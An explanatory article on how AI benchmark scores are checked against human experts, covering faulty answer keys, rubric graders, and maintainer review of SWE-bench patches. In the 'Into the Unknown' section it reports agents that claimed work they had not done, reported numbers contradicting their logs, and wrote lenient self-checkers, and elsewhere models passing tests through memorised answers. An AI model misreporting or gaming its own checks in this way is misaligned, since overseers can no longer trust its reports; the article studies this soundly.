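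These comparisons took the experts more than an hour each on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict their preferences. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Tossing a coin would produce agreement of about 50%, so the five-point gap is larger than it may seem. Under the simple model used above for doctors, in which each expert makes independent mistakes, 71% agreement between two experts implies that each one matches the underlying consensus about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with a single expert 66% of the time then matches the consensus about 75% of the time. The model ignores ties and assumes that every comparison has a right answer, which the experts might dispute.

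An average over 44 occupations can also hide large differences between them. A grader might judge spreadsheets about as well as an accountant but judge legal briefs poorly, so a law firm would need the figure for briefs.

Leniency is a separate problem from agreement. In a 2026 benchmark of business cases, the automated judge's scores were 6.4 points higher than those of human graders. If the gap were the same for every system, the ranking would not change. But a company that used any system scoring above 70 would accept some that its own staff would have scored in the mid-60s.

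## Agreement studies in scientific reasoning and research

Designers of science benchmarks usually try to limit disagreement among graders by asking questions with one correct answer, so the grader only has to compare each reply with a stored answer. But the comparison is misleading if the stored answer is wrong, and audits of two well-known benchmarks have found many such errors.

### How experts decide that a question has an answer

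David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, in November 2023. Someone with a PhD, or studying for one, wrote each question and explained the answer. Two other experts in the same field then tried to answer it, as did three experts from other fields. The outsiders could search the web freely, because the designers wanted questions that nobody could simply look up. A question normally qualified for GPQA Diamond, the strictest subset, only if both experts chose the writer's answer and most of the outsiders did not. It could still qualify if one expert chose wrongly but recognised the mistake after reading the explanation.

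This rule treats agreement as evidence that a question is objective. Two experts guessing among four options have only a 1 in 16 chance of both picking the writer's answer, so their agreement usually means that the question makes sense to specialists. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is true, because two experts who learned from the same textbook may share a mistake, and an expert who concedes after reading an explanation may have accepted a bad one.

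*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark was released, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Once a model does better than the people who checked the answer key, their agreement no longer settles whether the model or the key is right when the two differ.

### Wrong answers in the key

To build a harder test, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They state that each question has a known, unambiguous and easily verified solution. They first tried every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. The remaining questions went to graduate-level reviewers, then to the organisers and expert reviewers for approval.

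Rejecting questions that models can answer makes an exam harder, but it also raises the share of questions with a wrong stored answer. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong stored answer, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of the sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. If 49 faulty questions survive, their share rises from 5% to about 20% (49 of 239). The reviewers might have caught some of these, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

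FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agents on Humanity's Last Exam, and then audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. One of its agents searched for published evidence about each answer, and independent specialists also reviewed the answers. They found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the exam's answer for 29% of the questions, according to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation. A contradiction in the literature doesn't prove that the exam's answer is wrong, since published papers also contain mistakes.

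A dispute about the diet of snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, shows how much work a single answer can take. One argument on the LessWrong page was that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so there can be no records of snakeflies eating the species in question. Another contribution cited the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, according to which snakeflies reached New Zealand around 1900 but did not become established. Settling the matter would require searching old entomological records, which no reviewer could do in a few minutes.

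The exam's organisers responded with their own checks and reported an error rate of 18%. According to the post, the rate on the same health-focused questions rose to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's figure, when experts' disagreement was counted differently. The measured error rate of an answer key therefore depends on how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided how to classify each question. If a question looked faulty but repairable, two independent teams each proposed a repair, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. They approved 668 questions as they stood and revised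 1,143. Some revisions concerned the wording or the worked solution, so the second figure is not a count of wrong answers. They classed the other 689 as uncertain, for example because experts still disagreed or the question needed a specialist whom the team didn't have.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Zhai and colleagues treat the link between errors and models' confidence as evidence that the revisions worked. Some of that evidence is circular, because models' answers had helped identify the faulty questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have been more willing to accept an answer that several models had already given.

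Even in mathematics, where an answer key should be easiest to get right, expert vetting can miss many errors. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrections and 12 removals among the original 350 problems. An earlier human review had suggested errors in only about one problem in 20.

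Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that models' scores rose after the correction but their ranking stayed much the same. The faulty version therefore still ranked the models fairly well, but it gave a poor estimate of how many of the problems each could solve.

Some of the errors were in the few sample problems that Epoch had published to show what the benchmark was like. Epoch's change log, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, records that one sample was misprinted. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed. Another sample contained a formula that made no sense. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, nobody seems to have told Epoch until the post's author did. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake.

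To check a key properly, someone has to solve the problem again without relying on the stored answer. A strong model reduces this work by narrowing down which keys to check. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong. A model that solves 30% of the sound problems will disagree with the key most of the time, and only about 7% of those disagreements will be due to a wrong key. For a model that solves 90%, the figure is about 34%, and the list of disagreements is much shorter. Better models may therefore help explain why so many errors came to light in 2026. But a reviewer who checks only the disagreements will miss every problem on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

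### Rubrics written with scientists

Research seldom produces a single answer that a benchmark could store. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, without the original code. They spent several weeks per paper writing a rubric with one of its authors. Each rubric divides large aims, such as reproducing the main contributions, into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements, which cover the code, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. The final score is a weighted average. Because the published papers left out some details, the researchers also gave the agents clarifications from the papers' authors.

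An expert needs tens of hours to mark one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model to do the marking. For each requirement, the model read the paper, the rubric and the ten files it had ranked most relevant. They tested it on hand-marked attempts at five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 against the human marks, compared with 0.49 for random marking, and cost about $66 per paper. The larger o1 scored 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

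Starace and colleagues call the cheaper judge a reasonable stand-in for a human one, though less accurate than an expert. The test treats a single set of human marks as the truth, so there is no practitioner score to compare with the judge's 0.83. People wrote the test attempts from scratch or adapted them from the original authors' code. A judge might do worse on an agent's attempt, especially if the agent had learned to make unfinished work look finished. Starace and colleagues say this kind of stress test has yet to be done.

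Starace and colleagues measured how well people do at the task. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1. Starace and colleagues also expected even the original authors' code to fall short of full marks, because it was often incomplete or contained bugs. All 20 papers had earned a prominent place at a leading conference, so a perfect score requires more than researchers had to do to earn that place.

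Another version of the benchmark has the judge read the code without anyone running it. This cuts the cost of grading by about 85%, but o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. Code that looks right to a judge often fails to produce the result, and in the full version the judge can see that it failed.

FrontierScience uses rubrics for shorter tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Forty-five scientists wrote problems like those in their own research, each of which should take at least three to five hours. Each problem has a ten-point rubric, and an answer with at least seven points counts as a success. In a problem about waves in a plasma, for example, one point goes to limiting the analysis to the first two harmonics and another to the correct formula when the plasma is cold. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the whole answer and returns a single total. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25%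 of the 60 research problems, compared with 77% of the benchmark's Olympiad questions, which have short stored answers.

Wang and colleagues write that the marks models gave "did not meaningfully differ" from those people gave, but their main text gives no agreement figure. They also did not measure how well scientists do on the problems. The 25% could therefore reflect a weak model, a judge that overlooks valid reasoning or a rubric that rewards only its author's approach. The researchers made the last of these more likely by discarding or rewriting problems on which OpenAI's models scored highly. A rubric with an eccentric requirement would pass that filter more easily than a fair one, much as a wrong answer key does in Humanity's Last Exam. At least two other experts reviewed each research problem, which should have removed some of these requirements.

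### Fifteen problems that nobody had solved

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 15 research problems without known solutions, whereas in both previous benchmarks someone already knew what a good result looked like. Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, each chose one or more of their own papers, proposed follow-ups that would deserve publication if done well, and said what each follow-up would have to achieve. Some problems require the agent to beat an existing method. About half are more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

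Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' answers into a task description and two rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Some edits made vague phrases definite, such as changing the "vast majority" of five test functions to at least four of the five. Another replaced a particular software setting, which the model's draft had required, with the physical condition behind it, that an isolated atom has zero energy. An agent that met this condition in another way would have failed the draft item.

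A submission has to be honest, complete and good enough. The integrity rubric covers honesty, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. The other rubric covers whether the required files and records are there and whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. The agents could read all the conditions before they started, so Lee and colleagues set the standard in advance, whereas Peter Kirgis and colleagues had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers judge agents' attempts afterwards.

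Nine agents each tried all 15 problems. They had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. The researchers restarted any agent that stopped early, up to five times. GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 submissions four times, and an item passed if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable.

No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Submissions that passed every integrity item |
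|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 of 15 |

Of the 135 submissions, 90 had a paper that did not match the code, 85 had reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 included claims of work the agent had not done. Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, but it did not meet the scientist's conditions for success. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the rule to require only 90% of the items on scientific success, 12 submissions met that part of the standard.

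The researchers also read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that program. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

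### How the scientists' criticisms compared with the grader's

To validate the grader, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists who wrote the original papers to read three follow-up papers each, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without knowing which agent had written which. The scientists said whether each paper had met the goal of the follow-up, what major weaknesses they would raise as a reviewer, and whether it came close to their own in quality or impact. Lee's team split the replies into separate criticisms, then counted how many of these the rubrics addressed (coverage) and how often the grader's verdict on those matched the scientist's (fidelity).

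| What the scientists assessed | Coverage, averaged over papers | Agreement on covered criticisms, averaged over papers | Criticisms both covered and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the goal of the follow-up | 100% | 100% | 41 of 41 |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 97% | 80% | 104 of 133 (78%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 89% | 69% | 35 of 73 (48%) |

The last column combines the two measures, and its totals count every criticism equally. For scientific quality, the grader reproduced fewer than half of the scientists' criticisms. The averages over papers look better because the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms on the papers that scientists criticised most.

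One criticism shows why more items might not close the gap. Mitchell Wood and Aidan Thompson's original paper was about SNAP, a method for estimating the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The follow-up was to replace SNAP's hand-built description of each atom's surroundings with one learned by a model. The scientist who read an agent's attempt complained that it summarised earlier work but did "not [say] how it motivated the present work". The rubric had two items on this, including one on whether the published literature gave grounds for the new description. A scientist had already edited that item's wording to include more fields. The grader passed both items with high confidence because the agent's paper compared its method with several others by name.

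The scientist agreed that the comparisons were there but objected that they didn't explain why the method took the form it did. To notice this, a reader has to ask what problem each earlier method left unsolved and whether the new design responds to it. Lee and colleagues conclude that such judgements should stay with expert reviewers. A grader trained on many such criticisms might learn to predict some of them, as the medical judge trained on physicians' marks did, but 73 criticisms would be a very small training set.

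The perfect agreement about meeting the goal is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison included only the scientists' criticisms, so a grader that failed every item on every paper would also have agreed with all 41. The comparison can show that the grader misses faults, as it missed some of the weaknesses the reviewers identified, but not how often it finds fault with sound work. The scientists also helped write the rubrics, and only one of them read each paper. Another scientist might have raised different objections, since reviewers of ordinary papers often disagree.

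Lee and colleagues tested consistency separately, by having two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times each.

| Share of cases in which all four verdicts agreed | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether the submission was honest | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Whether it was honest and complete | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it met all the conditions | 100% | 98.1% |
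| Single items on the integrity rubric | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Single items on the other rubric | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single items but less consistent on whole submissions. One changed verdict can reverse a submission's result only if the submission passes everything else. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent in two rows because it never passed any of these submissions as both honest and complete.

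The second judge's figures also cast some doubt on the headline result. Its four readings disagreed on whether the submission was honest and complete for 11 of the 52 submissions, all of which GPT-6 Astra had failed every time. One submission must have met every condition in at least one reading. A majority of readings might still have rejected it, but the count of zero depends partly on the choice of judge. GPT-6 Astra was also both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, and the scientists did not read any of its papers in the validation study.

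### Would the grader recognise a success?

Because no submission succeeded, the study has no direct evidence about how the grader would treat a good one. That matters because every item has to pass. Suppose a rubric has 40 items and the grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently. A paper that deserves to pass them all then has this chance of doing so:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

The grader would judge 95% of the items on a sound paper correctly but still reject about 87% of sound papers. If it wrongly failed only 1% of items, it would pass about 67% of sound papers.

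Grading each submission four times helps if the mistakes are random, but not if the grader misreads the same sentence in the same way every time. If they are random, an item fails wrongly only when at least two of the four verdicts are wrong, which happens about 1.4% of the time, and the chance that a sound paper passes rises to about 57%. Most of the mistakes may also fall on a few unusual papers, in which case more sound papers would pass than this calculation suggests. PaperBench is much less sensitive to such mistakes because it averages its items, so one wrong verdict among hundreds barely changes the score.

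Some of the conditions may also be stricter than research practice. The most common failure, in 128 of the 135 submissions, was inadequate files or records. The required records include, for example, a timestamped plan from before the experiments. Requiring them makes sense for an agent that may invent results, but many published papers would fail the same test, judging by the state of the code that Starace and colleagues found behind well-received papers.

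The researchers could test the grader on work that is known to be good. A scientist could carry out one of the 15 follow-ups, or the researchers could write conditions for a follow-up that another group has already published. They would then put that paper among the agents' submissions without telling the grader. If the grader passed most such papers, a score of zero for the agents would be much stronger evidence that their work was inadequate. Doing this for all 15 problems would take months of scientists' time, but even three or four papers would reveal a grader that rejects nearly everything.

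The findings about integrity are more reliable than the overall score. If a number in a paper contradicts the paper's own log, anyone can see this by opening both files, and one confirmed contradiction is enough to distrust the paper. The differences between agents are also too large for occasional grading mistakes to explain, as GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the integrity items and GLM-5.3 passed 54%. It is much less certain how far the best submissions were from being publishable in a journal.

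### What a proof checker leaves open

Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes mathematics as a field where answers "can be verified automatically". FrontierMath does this by comparing an answer with a stored one, which may itself be wrong. A proof checker needs no stored answer, because it tests the steps of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Every step has to pass, and a long proof may have many thousands, so a grader that was wrong about 5% of steps would be useless. A proof checker applies exact rules and almost never makes a mistake.

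The checker cannot test whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes this as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q ≤ 2." That version is trivial because if p is smaller than q, then p − q is negative and so less than 2, however far apart the primes are. The author forgot to require that q − p is also small. A checker would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, and only someone who compared it with the original conjecture would see that the conjecture was still open.

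The same division of labour applies to the 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, and for those a mathematician can trust the steps and concentrate on the definitions and the theorem. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so specialists have to read their proofs line by line.

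A formal proof also does not show that a theorem was worth proving. A checker accepts a proof that 7 × 8 = 56 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. Mathematicians value a result for what it explains, what it connects and whether its method works on other problems. They may not know whether the method works elsewhere for years. Someone has to decide which of the 722 manuscripts deserve mathematicians' attention, when they also have other AI-assisted work to assess. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

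## Blind review by practitioners of work that passed a benchmark

Maintainers of a software project decide whether to merge each proposed change into the project's code or send it back. Researchers can use that decision to check a benchmark by asking maintainers whether they would merge changes that passed its automated tests. If the tests covered everything maintainers care about, the maintainers would merge nearly all of these changes.

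The comparison is fair only if the maintainers don't know who wrote each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey in which 146 reviewers were less willing to accept an AI refactoring (a reorganisation of code that doesn't change its behaviour) than a human one, and only 21 were more willing. The reviewers' experience made no detectable difference. The maintainers also need to review some human-written changes, because they reject some of those too.

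### A first attempt without maintainers

METR tried part of this design in 2025, when its own staff reviewed an agent's work. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The same tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the human authors' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They recorded these faults:

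| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working core function but indicated little about anything else. Four changes are too few to establish this, but it is what one would expect if the tests checked only behaviour. The staff estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original work took. They knew that an AI had written every change they judged, did not maintain either project, and did not review any human changes in the same way as a baseline.

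### Four maintainers and 296 AI patches

METR corrected all three weaknesses the following year. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counts in the appendix suggest that 265 of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests and that the other 31 were failures METR included as a side check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

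METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood before the original repair. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, where they normally work, and accepted it or asked for changes. They also gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They knew that humans had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which. METR doesn't claim that the blinding was perfect, since a maintainer could remember a patch from years before or recognise an AI's habits. Because each maintainer saw several attempts at the same problem, METR checked whether they became harsher over time and found no sign of it.

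The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR reports that, averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test score, or 24.2 points lower after adjusting for their strictness with human patches. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So the maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed, or a little over 40% after adjustment. METR's summary gives the adjusted share as "roughly half".

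The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the project's standards are unusually high or just that maintainer's.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected patches for not solving the problem, for breaking other code, and for poor code quality, such as verbosity or departures from the project's conventions. The complaints about code quality show a gap in coverage, because the tests didn't check style. A patch that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem shows a failure of fidelity, because the tests are supposed to measure only whether the code works.

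The mix of reasons maintainers gave for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and did not work. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more acceptable overall, but their failures were milder, with more patches that worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.

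GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, but its test score did not show this. It had 61 passing patches in the sample, against 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Based on the tests, the horizon was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Based on the maintainers' verdicts, it was 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 8 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, but a buyer who relied on the tests would have thought the two models were much closer than the maintainers did.

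### What the adjustment assumes

The adjusted score is the share of a model's patches that maintainers accept, divided by the share of human patches they accept. If they accept 34% of the model's patches and 68% of the human patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%. A model whose patches they accepted as often as human ones would score 100%.

Dividing in this way treats the 68% as the maintainers' sensitivity. It assumes that all 47 human patches deserved to be merged, that the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them, and that they would wrongly reject an equally good AI patch just as often. It also assumes that they never accept a bad patch, which is a specificity of 100% in the formula for correcting a judge's error rates. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the same 34% would correspond to a true rate of

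(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41

and the adjusted score of 50% would be too generous.

Whether the adjustment is fair depends on why maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had merged. Some of the rejections were probably due to chance. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study by Le and colleagues in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118 of them. Those developers did not maintain the projects, so they may have disagreed more than maintainers would. METR's maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections must have been over small problems. Standards may also have risen since the projects merged the originals. Chance and higher standards would each affect AI patches equally, so dividing by 68% would be reasonable if they explain the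 rejections.

Other causes would affect only the human patches. Contributors often fix several problems in one patch, and a maintainer who was shown only one of them might object to the extra code. That would make the baseline too low and the models' adjusted scores too high. A maintainer who remembered a patch would be more likely to accept it again, which would have the opposite effect.

The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, the margin of error on 68% is about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals leave out. Within that margin, the adjusted gap could be from 16 to 30 points. For the gap to disappear, the maintainers' usual acceptance rate for such human patches would have to be about 39%, far below the roughly 55% at the low end of the margin. The evidence therefore supports a gap well, at least for these maintainers, but its size is much less certain.

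### One attempt each, and no models from 2026

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review and resubmit it. METR stresses that its results do not show a limit on what the models can do, since better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style. A team whose engineers review an agent's work and return it for revision would get a higher share of acceptable patches than 23%. A team that merges the work unread risks accepting patches that pass the tests but do not work.

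The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. This made the review more lenient than a real one. In the 2025 study, all four changes that passed had too few tests of their own.

METR is much less confident about the trend than about the gap. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference was reversed. These figures can't show whether newer models are closing the gap.

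Nobody seems to have repeated the review with models from 2026. The nearest thing is FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 of its tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. FrontierCode is graded by tests and a language model, so it needs the kind of check that METR gave SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in accuracy over other benchmarks, which they describe in one place as a lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications, both false positives and false negatives, than other leading benchmarks. They give no score for ordinary human contributions. Epoch AI notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since replaced the version Epoch describes with version 2.0.

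Cognition could answer most of these doubts by mixing patches that pass every blocker with human patches for the same tasks and asking maintainers which they would merge. Merge records from live projects include newer agents, but the reviewers usually know who submitted the code. A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that the work is good either, since *Merged, Not Measured* found that nearly half of the merged speed improvements changed the software's behaviour on inputs their tests never reached.

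### Tests that reject sound work

METR's maintainers mostly looked for bad patches that had passed, but tests can also reject good ones. OpenAI looked for this second error because the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and it wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced software engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems.

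In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, the model must make a diagram tool read the types that programmers write into their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created and the description never mentions. A working solution that uses another name fails before the tests can check it. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One original patch repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one of them, so a model that does what it was asked fails the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

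In METR's side check, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem (3.7%). This gives a very different impression from the previous result, but the two are compatible because their samples and questions differ.

| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examined | 138 problems | 31 failed patches for 27 problems |
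| How they were chosen | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | Leftovers from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample |
| Who judged | Experienced software engineers | Maintainers of the projects |
| Question | Are the tests and description fair? | Would you merge this patch? |
| Result | 59.4% seriously flawed | 1 problem with a valid patch rejected |

OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, which raises the share of flawed ones, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may include more flawed ones. Many of the patches that failed flawed tests may also have had real faults that a maintainer would reject.

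METR's figure is also very uncertain. If the 27 problems had been a random sample, one wrongful rejection would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. METR counted all failed patches as unacceptable, so a higher rate would narrow its main gap. At 19%, about 8% of all attempts would have failed the tests but been acceptable to maintainers, and the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. A benchmark can therefore reject some acceptable work and still overstate, on balance, how much of a model's work maintainers would accept.

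A test with an unfair requirement rewards a model that has seen the answer, so the two kinds of error do not simply cancel out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added the option, which could only have come from its training data. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt models from three companies, and each model could reproduce original repairs or details of the problem statements for some tasks. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

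### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It then audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

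This audit also counted tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' route gave a figure of 4.1%. Neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true numbers may be higher. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, although more than 27% were broken, so they must have passed at least 7% of all the tasks despite a broken test or description. They could have done this by guessing the missing requirement, remembering it or satisfying a test that checked too little.

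OpenAI's engineers were outsiders to most of these projects, but this hardly matters for much of the audit. Anyone who can read code can see that a test requires a function name that isn't in the description. Outsiders have more trouble judging whether a patch follows a project's conventions, which is why METR needed maintainers.

### Researchers judge attempts at their own questions

A research paper can't pass a set of tests as a software patch can, but a researcher can still say whether she would accept it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents therefore could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model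 use and access to powerful computers for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resemble its training data.

| Reviewer's score | Personas | Detecting changed data |
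|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering almost unaided. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result in their papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. Both projects would probably have scored well on a benchmark that checked whether the experiments ran and the numbers could be reproduced.

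The reviewers objected to the agents' choice of experiments and to the conclusions they drew. The agent working on changed data tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, found the choices of experiment "bizarre".

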